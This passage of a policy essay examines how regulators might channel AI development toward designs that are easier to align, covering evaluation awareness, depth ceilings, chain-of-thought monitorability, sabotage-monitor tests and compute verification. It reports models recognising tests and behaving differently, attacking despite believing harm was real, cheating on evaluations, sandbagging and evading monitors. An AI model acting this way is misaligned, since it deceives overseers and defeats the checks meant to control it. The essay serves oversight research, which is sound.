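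Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

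Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that a design is sound if unsound designs can recognise the test. Suppose a regulator thinks a design has an even chance of being sound, and that sound designs pass a test 95 per cent of the time. If unsound designs pass 20 per cent of the time, a pass raises the regulator's confidence to 83 per cent. If unsound designs pass 80 per cent of the time because most of them recognise the test, a pass raises it only to 54 per cent, which hardly justifies running the test. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research reached a similar view of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The model recognised tests so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

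Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals, so that they can detect when a model recognises a test without writing this down, and can steer its internal state during the test. Højmark and colleagues use invented documents to change what the model believes before the test begins, which leaves no suspicious instruction in the prompt. Neither method fully solves the problem, but both are harder for a model to see through than a more realistic simulated office.

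### Scores that mostly measure ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of dozens of models on standard capability tests into one score, then checked how closely the results on safety tests followed it. Some followed it very closely. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. A model that knows more makes fewer mistakes, so developers could report progress on "truthfulness" without having worked on honesty. More capable models looked less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, again mainly because they knew more.

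If safety scores rise with capability, a regulator who compares designs can be misled. Suppose that among ordinary models, each extra point of capability goes with another 0.6 points on a safety test. An ordinary model scores 60 for capability and 75 for safety, and a new design scores 70 and 82. The new design seems seven points safer, but an ordinary model with a capability score of 70 would be expected to score 81 for safety, so only one of the seven points is evidence that the new design is safer.

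In later work by OpenAI, its models improved substantially on a set of beneficial traits between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Thinking in April 2026, but they also became much more capable over that year, so this comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement. OpenAI then trained models from the same starting point with the same amount of reinforcement learning compute, and gave one of them a small share of examples that rewarded the traits. That model did substantially better on tests similar to the examples and improved on a range of others. Because so little else differed between the models, the improvement is good evidence for the training method. Trials of a new architecture would likewise need a matched ordinary model for comparison.

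Matching models by capability assumes that the capability scores are accurate. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and a model that cheats can appear to have an ability it lacks. Regulators would have to check the transcripts before using the scores to compare models.

### Developers judging their own designs

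The people who know most about a design are usually those who built it. They can mislead a regulator without lying, by picking tests that suit their design, blaming a failed run on a bug, and no longer looking for problems once the results are good. Governments would have the same bias if the choice of design gave their own companies an advantage.

Outside evaluators currently have little defence against this. Planned Obsolescence, written by someone who works at METR, describes how METR assessed the risk of losing control of AI at four leading companies. METR had to justify each question in advance by its link to misalignment. It could ask whether a company used an architecture that reasons in internal numbers (all four said no), but not for a detailed description of the company's training. Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they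 had shared. A friend of the writer compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners if they knew of any unlocked doors.

The author wants all the research to be public, and thinks that scientists at competing companies would make especially good critics because they have the expertise and the motive. Rivals would find faults that a design's supporters overlook, but they would also have reason to exaggerate those faults. A regulator who relied on rivals alone would therefore make fewer false approvals but more false rejections.

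### Denatured uranium and plutonium

Governments have once before considered an international agreement that relied partly on a safer form of a dangerous technology. In March 1946, a US State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a board of advisers under David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority run the dangerous parts of nuclear work, such as producing bomb fuel. Individual countries could run safer reactors, some of them on "denatured" fuel. Engineers would denature uranium or plutonium by mixing in another form of the same element, which spoils the material for bombs but leaves it useful in reactors. The two forms are almost identical chemically, so separating them again would require a large plant that inspectors could find.

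Within weeks, scientists from the wartime bomb project said publicly that denaturing would make control easier but could not rule out weapons by itself. The protection has held up fairly well for uranium, and most reactors still use fuel too dilute for a bomb. But centrifuges later made separation cheaper and easier to hide. The protection was much weaker for plutonium. The United States exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium in 1962 and disclosed the test 15 years later. Nobody had relied on the mistake, because the 1946 plan never took effect.

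Part of the protection came from how hard it was to undo, and undoing it became easier as technology improved. Some AI designs may be even easier to convert. A rival could turn a non-agentic predictor into an agent with a short program that uses the predictor to find the action most likely to work and then carries it out.

The comparison in two ways makes AI regulators' task look easier than it is. Physicists in 1946 understood the relevant laws and could calculate a good deal about a bomb before building one, while nobody can calculate from a training recipe what a large network will do. Uranium also has the same properties whether or not an inspector is measuring it, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested.

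### Weakened bacteria

Biologists did better in the 1970s, when they learned to move genes between organisms and worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules that banned a few experiments and set conditions on the rest. Experiments that seemed riskier had to be done in more secure laboratories, using weaker bacteria to carry the new genes.

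NIH sorted the bacteria into three grades. EK1 covered ordinary laboratory strains of *E. coli*. EK2 required laboratory tests showing that no more than about one in 100 million cells would keep the new genes alive outside the laboratory. EK3 required confirmation in animals and other realistic surroundings. Roy Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama built a strain designed to die without a nutrient that is scarce outside the laboratory. Some early versions survived anyway by covering themselves in a protective slime, so the researchers removed that ability. NIH eventually certified a later strain, χ1776, as an EK2 host.

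NIH relaxed the rules in 1978, and several more times in the following years, as evidence came in that the ordinary strains were less dangerous than people had feared. By the early 1980s most experiments needed little special protection. The first judgement had been too cautious, but the mistake did fairly little harm because NIH expected to revise it.

An AI regime could copy the grades and the revisions, but it would have a harder job. A flask holds billions of bacteria, so researchers can count survivors even when only one in 100 million survives. Testers can also collect 100 million answers from an AI model, but the answers all come from the same weights and may share a fault that only an unusual situation reveals. Unlike bacteria, a model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. And NIH mostly had to loosen its rules, which is popular, whereas AI regulators might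 have to withdraw a design that companies had already built products on.

### A staged procedure

Regulators can guard against many of these errors by making approval gradual and easy to lose. A reasonable procedure would have four stages:

1. In small trials, the developer and an outside team train models of at least three sizes, next to ordinary models of similar capability. They repeat the runs from different random starts and test versions saved along the way.
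2. The developer records predictions for a larger model and states which results would count as failure. Outside forecasters record their own.
3. In a larger trial, the team uses perhaps ten times as much computation as before. The outsiders choose some of the tests and keep them secret.
4. The regulator provisionally approves the training recipe for one further step in size, and withdraws approval if the predictions fail in monitored use.

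Recording predictions matters because a developer with time to explain a result can make almost any result look acceptable. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, offers a partial example. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Schulz sets out what would have to be true before a safety case could rest on reading a model's reasoning, and has opened prediction markets on several of these milestones. He also warns that a model may deliberately underperform in tests of whether it can hide its reasoning. Scher proposes that laboratories register research plans in advance so that inspectors can check compliance. Inspectors could also use these records to see which trials a developer had started and then dropped.

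### One design worked through

LawZero's Predictor would suit this procedure, since the group already plans small trials comparing it with ordinary models. Before a trial with 100 billion weights, LawZero might predict that changing the Predictor's beliefs about what graders reward will shift its answers by less than five percentage points in every saved version. LawZero has a theoretical reason to expect this, because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero might also predict that the Predictor needs less than three times the computation of an equally capable ordinary model, and that this ratio will not grow as the models get larger.

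The following example uses invented rates to show how often the procedure would be wrong; real rates would be hard to estimate. Suppose that 1,000 designs look as promising as the Predictor and 300 of them are sound, meaning that they really are easier to align at full scale. In the small trials, 90 per cent of the sound designs pass, as do 40 per cent of the unsound ones. In the larger trial, 90 per cent of the remaining sound designs pass, as do 25 per cent of the remaining unsound ones. Monitored use then exposes 60 per cent of the unsound designs that are left, and regulators wrongly withdraw 5 per cent of the sound ones.

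| Point in the procedure | Sound designs left | Unsound designs left | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 300 | 700 | 70% |
| After the small trials | 270 | 280 | 51% |
| After the larger trial | 243 | 70 | 22% |
| After monitored use | 231 | 28 | 11% |

A regulator who approved designs after the small trials would be wrong about half the time. Using the full procedure, the regulator would approve 259 designs, 28 of them wrongly, but would also reject 69 sound designs, or 23 per cent of all the sound ones.

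Whether that is good enough depends on how much more harm a false approval does than a false rejection. If it does ten times as much, approval makes sense only when the chance that a design is unsound is below one in 11, or about 9 per cent, so the Predictor, at 11 per cent, should stay in trials. A stricter larger trial, which passed 70 per cent of sound designs and 10 per cent of unsound ones, would reduce the final unsound share to 6 per cent but increase false rejections to about 120 of the 300 sound designs. Those rejections are easier to accept if several candidates are in trials at once than if the regime is relying on a single design.

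The calculation assumes that each stage gives an unsound design a new chance to fail. Suppose that 100 of the 700 unsound designs produce models that recognise every test and behave well throughout, including in monitored use. The original procedure then approves 124 unsound designs, which make up 35 per cent of all approved designs. The stricter trial would raise that share to 38 per cent, because it rejects more of the sound designs and none of these 100. Regulators would need a different kind of evidence to catch them, such as signs in a model's internals that it has recognised the test.

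Regulators would also have to limit repeat attempts. An unsound design with a 40 per cent chance of passing the small trials has a 78 per cent chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts, so every attempt should count, including those the developer abandoned.

Repeated attempts also weaken the safety argument for the Predictor. LawZero's argument depends on developers not choosing between versions by how well they did in use, and a regulator who withdraws one version and approves another is making such a choice. The damage is limited if withdrawals are rare. When one version in four passes, selection can raise the share of dangerous versions among those approved by at most a factor of four. If developers tried thousands of versions until one passed, the factor could run into the thousands, and the bound that made the design attractive would give little assurance.

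## Rules that could channel research

Staged trials tell a regulator about one design at a time. An agreement also needs general rules, so that developers know which designs they may pursue before they spend money on them, and each government knows what the other has promised. Such a rule could take at least five forms:

- a ban on named architectures
- a ceiling on a measured property, such as opaque serial depth
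- an outcome test, which any design may pass if overseers can show that they catch its misbehaviour
- a list of the aims for which developers may train a model
- a preference for progress from larger training runs over progress from new algorithms

### The monitorability tax

The more developers would gain by ignoring a rule, the stronger it has to be. If reasoning that people can't read gives the same performance at lower cost, each company will fear being the only one to forgo it. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo (2025) use the term "monitorability tax" for the overall cost to a developer of keeping a model monitorable, compared with the benefit to society. If the tax is low, voluntary promises between companies may be enough. If it is higher, governments might have to legislate, or refuse to buy models whose reasoning they can't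 read. A country that feared losing its AI industry to a rival would want an international agreement.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* uses the same phrase more narrowly, to mean the extra computation needed to use a small model that thinks for longer instead of a larger one that thinks briefly. The paper found that the small model can match the larger one and is easier to monitor.

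Nobody can measure the broader tax until an unreadable design beats the readable ones. Delaney and his two co-authors asked an informal sample of technical AI safety people to guess. The median guess was that, by the time AI reached human level, reasoning in internal numbers would be ten times as efficient as reasoning in readable text, but the guesses varied enormously. One of the three co-authors thought that coordination would probably fail if the tax was more than about threefold.

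These multiples are easier to judge as delays. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a company whose design needed ten times as much computation would be about 27 months behind an equally equipped rival. If it needed three times as much, the company would be 13 months behind. Giving up a design that saves 15 per cent, which is within one study's estimated range for looped models, would put it about two months behind. Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks without any treaty, so two months might be bearable, but a company is unlikely to accept 27 months unless its rivals have to as well.

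Delaney's group also worried, as Davidson does about Plan A, that companies would rush to use the forbidden designs if the agreement failed. If the permitted designs needed ten times as much compute, the switch would be like multiplying everyone's chips by ten overnight. The author who raised this worry was undecided but still thought readable reasoning was worth trying to preserve. The risk grows with the extra compute the permitted designs need, so it is greatest for the rules that most need a treaty to keep them in force.

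### Banning architectures by name

The simplest rule is a list of forbidden designs. Negotiators write the first version, and a technical committee adds new designs as researchers invent them. Inspectors can check compliance by reading a model's code, without running it. The ban also takes effect early, when a design is easiest to give up because a company hasn't yet built its products and staff around it.

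Engineers name designs after how they work, and the name is a poor guide to how much a model can reason without people being able to read it. Sheffield and colleagues discuss many designs that a list of names would misclassify. For example, a ban on "recurrent" models would cover Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, because it usually carries a hidden state from one token to the next. Yet engineers can do the same calculation in parallel, and Mamba's opaque serial depth, a measure of this unreadable reasoning, is only moderately greater than a transformer's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the depth of an older kind of recurrent network, however, grows in proportion to the length of the text.

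Text diffusion models draft a whole passage and then revise it repeatedly. Some pass only text from one revision to the next, while Google's DiffusionGemma also passes internal numbers, which makes it much deeper. A ban on diffusion would treat both kinds alike. A ban on reasoning in continuous numbers would miss "abstract chain of thought", in which the model writes in invented tokens that have no meaning in any human language.

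Looping has the same problem, because a company that could not loop 60 layers twice could build 120 layers instead.

### The MIRI draft treaty

A list can instead name what developers may do and forbid the rest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses this approach for part of its proposed halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that sorts training runs by how many arithmetic operations they take:

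| Size of training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |

The upper limit is low, below the about 4 × 10²⁴ operations used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. But at the rate of improvement Ho and colleagues estimated, a run at the limit could match R1 after 16 months of further progress, and more than 16 months have already passed.

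The draft therefore also restricts research that advances toward superintelligence or that would make the treaty harder to verify. It bans some of this research and controls the rest, which people may do only under monitoring. For training runs in the monitored band, developers would have to use approved methods, for example from a whitelist. A new algorithm in one of these runs would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

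The research rules matter most at small scale. The draft forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-class chips outside monitored sites. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two years to reach the upper limit. They would reach the lower limit in only a week, which is plenty of time to try out an idea on a small model.

Scher and colleagues want narrow restrictions that exempt AI for specific applications such as self-driving cars. This steers effort from general AI toward narrow AI, but does not select a general design that is easier to align. The methods on the coalition's whitelist would become the ones that remained in use worldwide, so a regulator who wanted to channel research toward such a design could use the same mechanism with a different list.

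Somebody would still have to decide which research advances toward superintelligence. One of the drafters admitted in an online exchange that they didn't yet have good answers about the details. A reader had suggested some tests, such as making researchers declare a specific task, or banning any system that would work well if others copied it into a different field. The copying test would have caught the transformer, which its inventors first used for translation, but it would also catch linear regression.

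### A ceiling on opaque serial depth

The leading companies already have a loose norm about depth. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommends that developers prefer architectures that need written text for long chains of reasoning, but says other considerations may override this. The norm sets no numerical limit, so nobody could determine whether OpenAI broke it with Astra.

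A standards body would set a ceiling on model depth, developers would calculate the depth of each planned model, and an outside evaluator would check the result. Below the ceiling, developers could use loops, extra layers or something new, whichever worked best. This would give companies a reason to look for better designs that stay shallow, which a list of named designs doesn't.

A treaty would have to specify how to count operations as well as the maximum number allowed. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a criterion by the researcher Fabien Roger, who would count an AI as reasoning mainly in text if no hidden path exceeded 100,000 operations in a row. By his count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so that limit would allow 250 loops. Redwood's approximate formula gives about 8,000 for the same pass, so the limit would allow only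 12.

The evidence on the effects of extra depth is also inconsistent. In a study of open models that the essay describes, making a network 1.3 times as deep doubled the length of the tasks it could do without writing. A ceiling at twice today's depth would then permit a sixfold increase in task length. The essay's author isn't confident in the figure and expects loops to help less than new layers. But the essay also mentions a rough estimate that doubling a model's ability to evade monitors in a sabotage test would take six to eight times as many layers. If evasion is the main concern, a twofold ceiling looks fairly safe. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher quoted in the essay, has been asking experts on circuit complexity and reports that so far they think a depth limit achieves much only if it is very low.

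Loops add another problem, because a company can change their number after training. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion weights, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Redwood's co-authors on the depth measure, warned that Astra's reported depth was consistent with OpenAI having chosen a low setting that it could easily raise. Regulators would therefore want to know both the depth a developer normally uses and the greatest depth at which the model works well.

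Sheffield and colleagues concede that applying their definition to a new design takes considerable human judgement, because the evaluator has to decide whether training has changed what the model's tokens mean. They discuss a more formal alternative that would count as readable any point where the model outputs only a few bits. This would be easier to adjudicate, but it would allow abstract chain of thought. They prefer the definition that requires judgement, which is probably right for now, although two hostile governments might constantly disagree about how to apply it.

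### Testing whether overseers catch misbehaviour

A proposal made in an online forum in 2026 leaves a model's design entirely to its developer. Laboratories would agree to use a model internally only if it still failed to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. In each test, the model gets an ordinary task, such as fixing a program, and a harmful side task to do secretly. The monitor is an AI of similar ability and may use whatever interpretability tools the laboratory uses in practice. The test measures whether the model could deceive its overseers if it tried, so a model with good intentions can fail the test.

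A developer who fails can improve the monitor or undo whatever made the reasoning unreadable. The rule would allow latent reasoning if researchers learned to read it, so the proposer hoped that people on both sides of the disagreement about chain of thought could accept it.

The proposer thought the hardest part was getting the model to try its best. Testers might train it on similar sabotage tasks, but with enough training against the monitor, almost any model might learn to evade it. The suggested compromise was to put about as much pressure on the model's written reasoning as ordinary training had. Redwood Research describes a range of levels, from a simple instruction to avoid detection, to a carefully optimised prompt, to training on the sabotage itself. A company that wanted to pass the test could argue that the simple instruction is enough.

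Another participant in the discussion objected that this argument would take place at the worst time, after the company had spent a fortune on the model and when its staff wanted to release it. Going back to an older architecture would mean retraining from scratch, so the company would more likely do a little extra training and declare the problem fixed. The tests would also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that testers had thought of.

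The proposer answered that it is easier to get a design withdrawn with evidence of harm than without it. The objector doubted that the evidence would come in time, because a new architecture might make little difference at first but cause hidden reasoning ability to improve more with each generation. If that ability doubled per generation under the old design and grew 2.5-fold under the new one, the gap would be only 25 per cent after one generation, which testers could easily overlook. After four generations the gap would be almost 2.5-fold, and the company would have built everything around the new design.

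The objection about timing is strongest when companies police themselves. Under a treaty, some of the testers would come from a rival country and would not care about the launch date. But they might want the model to fail and so argue for the harshest form of the test. Before either side had a model to defend, the parties would have to agree on how hard testers may push.

Ordinary models also keep getting better at reasoning without writing out their steps. Unless monitoring improves as fast, the test will eventually block every design, including the readable ones. That would be odd for a rule meant only to protect monitorability, but it has some appeal in a slowdown because it limits capability to what overseers can handle.

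### Permitted training aims

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes allowing post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, only for approved aims. These could include resistance to manipulation, a lower tendency to misbehave, and narrow scientific work in fields such as medicine and formally verified code. Inspectors inside the laboratories would look at what each dataset teaches. They would also measure the model's capability and efficiency before and after post-training, and could stop its release or forbid the training tasks that produced a large gain.

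The list affects spending more than model design. A company with idle chips and few permitted uses for them may well spend far more on safety training than it otherwise would. However, the rule doesn't restrict architecture, so a model could receive only approved training and still be unreadable.

Research aims also overlap. A model that practises writing verified code will presumably get better at programming in general, which is a large part of AI research. The before-and-after measurement is meant to detect this, but a regulator would have to apply it to the combined effect of all updates. Ten safety updates that each raised capability by 2 per cent would together raise it by 22 per cent, though none would look large on its own. A good aim also does not guarantee a good result, as the experiment on OpenAI's o3 suggests.

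### Preferring larger training runs to new methods

Plan A's regulators try to get most of the improvement in AI from additional training computation, because a government can shut down chips but can't take back an algorithm that a covert project has learned. For the same reason, they prefer new methods that are hard to copy.

A rule that computation must account for "most of the improvement" could be a weak limit. Suppose computation grows 100-fold between 2026 and 2033, as Davidson expects of the world's stock of chips. Methods could then improve almost 100-fold, and computation would still account for more than half of the progress on the usual logarithmic scale. Those better methods would make hidden chips nearly 100 times as useful. The rule would still slow progress, since methods would improve about 1,400-fold in seven years at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. But governments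 worried about covert projects would want a separate and much lower cap on methods.

It is also hard to separate the progress that comes from larger training runs from the progress that comes from better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten, and that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Methods whose benefit grows with scale, such as the transformer, make the separation harder, because a regulator could credit the same gain to the larger run or to the method.

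The rule has only an indirect effect on how easily AI systems can be aligned. It gives researchers more time with familiar designs, and plentiful chips make readable reasoning more practical. But it would hold back a new method that was both safer and more efficient, unless regulators made an exception.

### One looped model under five rules

Suppose a company's present model has 80 ordinary layers and a depth of 6,880 by Redwood's formula. The company wants to build a model that runs 60 layers twice, for a depth of 10,320. The new model would perform as well with 15 per cent less training computation. With some extra training, the company could later run the layers four times, for a depth of 20,640. A competitor wants to build a model with 120 ordinary layers, also with a depth of 10,320. The treaty's ceiling is 13,760, twice the depth of the first company's present model.

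| Rule | 60 layers run twice | 60 layers run four times | 120 ordinary layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on looped models | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Depth ceiling | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Outcome test | Allowed if the monitor still catches sabotage | More likely to fail | Allowed if the monitor still catches sabotage |
| Permitted training aims | Allowed | Allowed unless the extra training brings a large gain | Allowed |
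| Preference for larger training runs | Disfavoured | Disfavoured | Allowed |

The ban and the preference for larger runs both treat the company differently from its competitor, although an overseer would have about as much trouble with either model at that depth. The ban does so because of what the design is called. The preference has a better reason. The looped design is easy to describe and would let a covert project get about 18 per cent more out of its chips, which is a good argument against the model even if its reasoning is perfectly readable.

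The company's first version passes under the ceiling, but there would be a dispute over how the limit treats the adjustable number of loops. If the limit applies only to the depth in use, inspectors have to make sure that nobody increases the number of loops. If it applies to the greatest depth at which the model works well, the company could train the model to fail beyond two loops, and would have to show that a little further training doesn't restore its ability to use more.

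The list of training aims does not cover the 15 per cent saving, because it arises before post-training begins. The outcome test gives the most relevant result, but only after the company has paid for the model.

### Rules that are easy to check and rules that last

An inspector with access to the code can tell within a day whether a model uses loops, but a rule against loops may miss the designs that are dangerous in two years. The outcome test aims to ensure that overseers can catch sabotage, which would still make sense for a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet, but applying the test takes skilled people who will disagree. A limit on depth falls between these two rules. It covers many future designs, but regulators might have to lower the limit as training improves.

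Arms control has combined the two kinds of rule before. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not anyone has named it. It also lists particular chemicals that countries must declare and inspectors check. The general ban always covered Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. But the parties added them to the lists only in 2019, after a 2018 attack in England, so for more than two decades inspectors had no routine reason to look for them.

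An AI agreement could use names and depth in the same way, to decide which designs need a closer look. A company planning a looped model, or a model beyond a certain depth, would have to pass the outcome test at small scale and again before use. An ordinary design would face only the later test. Redwood Research proposes a similar voluntary scheme, in which companies would publish their criteria for suspect architectures and say beforehand what evidence would clear one. The reporting would include internal prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more easily at that stage.

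A hard ban would still be useful for designs far outside present practice. For example, a model that fed its internal numbers back into itself for thousands of steps would exceed any plausible ceiling, and governments would lose little by forbidding it until someone can interpret what it is doing.

### Exemptions for safety research

Delaney and colleagues recommend that outside researchers work on ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures, in case attempts to preserve the present ones fail. This work requires building some of the models that the rules discourage. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, had to train models that reason in internal numbers to find out how well monitors worked on them.

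The most practical way to limit such an exemption is to cap the size of the experiments. Training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes roughly 10²⁰ operations, about a hundredth of MIRI's lower threshold. A regulator could allow experiments of that size with forbidden designs if the researchers registered the experiments and didn't deploy the models. Anyone who shares Byrnes's fear of a powerful new algorithm that runs on a few chips would want even these experiments restricted to a few monitored sites.

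Regulators shouldn't rely on what applicants say their research is for, because almost any project can be described as safety work. A better criterion, from AI Frontiers, is to allow training that improves specific safety measures as long as capability doesn't rise much. But some useful safety methods may also raise capability, and a regulator who refused all of those would hold back some of the safety progress the slowdown was meant to allow.

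Some oversight tools need an exemption too. A system that translates a model's internal numbers into text can triple the depth of the combined system, so a strict depth ceiling might forbid it. Sheffield and colleagues would exempt systems that aren't general-purpose, including these tools and most image generators.

### Revising the rules

The Frontier Model Forum prefers readable architectures only until interpretability methods offer similar insight. A treaty would need to define "similar", perhaps as catching the same share of planted sabotage without the model's written reasoning as with it. The Forum also says that rewarding a model for each good step of reasoning could make it safer, although this would mean training the chain of thought, which it otherwise advises against. If that proves right, the treaty might need to change its rules.

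Redwood suggests that outsiders review the evidence about every six months, and possibly whenever a new technique greatly increases depth. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the computing thresholds after the treaty takes effect, and would require only a few countries to agree to a change. The council would at first include only the United States and China, so changes should be quick when the two agree.

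When the two countries disagree about whether to keep a ban on a design, the outcome depends on the default. If the ban lapses unless both renew it, either country can legalize a dangerous design by refusing to renew. If the ban stays until both agree to lift it, either can block a design that suits the other's industry. The second danger is probably more tolerable during a slowdown, because the harm is mostly delay. The countries could reduce that danger by agreeing in advance which test results would lift the ban automatically, and by leaving the tests to people whom neither government can dismiss alone.

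## Checking what research is being done

Under any agreement, each government will want evidence that the other is complying. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, lists the amount and location of computing power among the things governments can verify now or soon.

Channelling requires more than counting chips, because a chip count doesn't show whether a model writes out its reasoning or reasons in internal numbers ("neuralese"). Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives a ban on neuralese designs as an example of a rule that rival governments might adopt. Cankaya points out that the total number of operations in a training run reveals little about whether a developer has obeyed such a ban.

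Measuring the chips more closely helps only a little. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) reports the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Using five-second recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stands out largely because of the step in which the chip updates the model's weights. Permitted and forbidden designs both go through that step, so detecting it does not reveal which kind is being trained.

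Two related methods also look for training without distinguishing between designs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the chips' own sensors and includes 59 training jobs that the researchers disguised as something else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for training in the power draw of a whole data centre, so far only with synthetic data. Detecting training is enough at a site where none is allowed. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would create many such sites, because it confines training and experiments to special research data centres and lets the others run only approved models. Inspectors who understand AI research could then concentrate on the research sites.

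### Why small experiments escape notice

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computing each one took. About half needed less hardware than eight H100 chips. On a separate measure, about half needed fewer than roughly 10²¹ operations in total. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If researchers get 40 per cent of that in practice, eight chips would need

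10²¹ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 310,000 seconds

or a little under four days. The same eight chips would take far longer to do anything at full scale.

| Work | Operations | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| All the experiments in the original transformer paper | 4 × 10¹⁹ | About 3.5 hours |
| Innovation near the middle of Barnett's list | 10²¹ | About 4 days |
| A larger trial | 10²³ | About a year |
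| Frontier training run in 2025 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | About 100 to 1,000 years |

Reported chip-hours show a similar gap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train and the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million. By comparison, eight chips running for four days use 768 chip-hours.

Eight H100s fit into one server, which an ordinary office building can power. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep twice as many chips unmonitored. A frontier run of 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 chips about a month, and one of 10²⁶ would take them most of a year. A developer would have to buy, house, cool and power those chips.

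Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, which understates the computing power needed to find an innovation. Most ideas fail, and researchers usually have to confirm the successful ones on larger models. But even if they had to try 50 ideas at four days each to find a good one, a single server could test them all in under seven months. The catalogue also leaves out the secret methods of closed laboratories and everything done after a model has learned to predict text, a stage that has produced much of the recent progress.

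AI research may become easier to detect because it is using more computation. The number of operations used to develop a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett calculates that the median could reach 10²⁴ by 2028, run on about 1,000 H100s. Negotiators probably shouldn't count on this, because the trend comes from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of chips. Researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

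### Twenty-eight mechanisms

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing research that an agreement forbids, with three kinds of violator in mind. A government might run a covert project with excellent security and its own secret data centres. A known and mostly law-abiding organisation, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, might drift into forbidden research or do it deliberately. A rogue academic or small group might continue out of conviction, but would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach.

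| What the mechanisms target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, registration of research plans, tests of finished models |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of what AI systems are working on |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Keeping AI systems that can do AI research from leaking |

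Scher assumed MIRI's proposed halt and left open which research to forbid. Under a halt, an inspector may only need evidence that someone is training a large new model. Much of that training is legal under channelling, so the inspector has to find out how the model works. Most of the 28 mechanisms can't show this directly, but four can at least help: AI review of code, review of training runs, registration of research plans, and tests for unexplained gains in capability.

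### Reading the code

In AI-assisted code review, a declared laboratory gives an AI system access to all its production and research code, and perhaps to its experiment logs and research documents. The system reports only what matters for compliance, for instance that a program contains a new training algorithm, so foreign inspectors don't have to see the company's other secrets.

Inspecting the code is probably the most informative check for channelling, because the code contains the design. If a model runs its layers twice or feeds its internal numbers back into itself, the code has to specify that. Software can also calculate opaque serial depth from the architecture. The code shows which behaviour is rewarded in training, but not what the model will learn from the reward.

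Code review misses any code that staff don't submit. Scher raises two further difficulties: foreign inspectors need proof that every required review took place, and the reviewing AI must be competent, hard to trick and not secretly working against the check. Letting a company's own model review the designs of its successors would be unwise.

Reviewers can also examine each large training run before it starts. A developer who wants to use a declared cluster submits all the code, and the reviewers check that every method is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Under channelling, they would also check the design against the agreement's rules. This can expose research that every earlier check missed. A company might invent a forbidden design on a hidden server, but it would need far more chips to build a competitive model, and most large clusters would be under inspection.

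This review misses training on undeclared chips. It is also weak on training data, because better data can improve a model as much as a better algorithm can, and inspectors don't yet have a dependable way to prove which data a developer used. They would also have to decide what counts as a forbidden improvement in data, which is harder than recognising a loop in a program.

### Proving that the code is what ran

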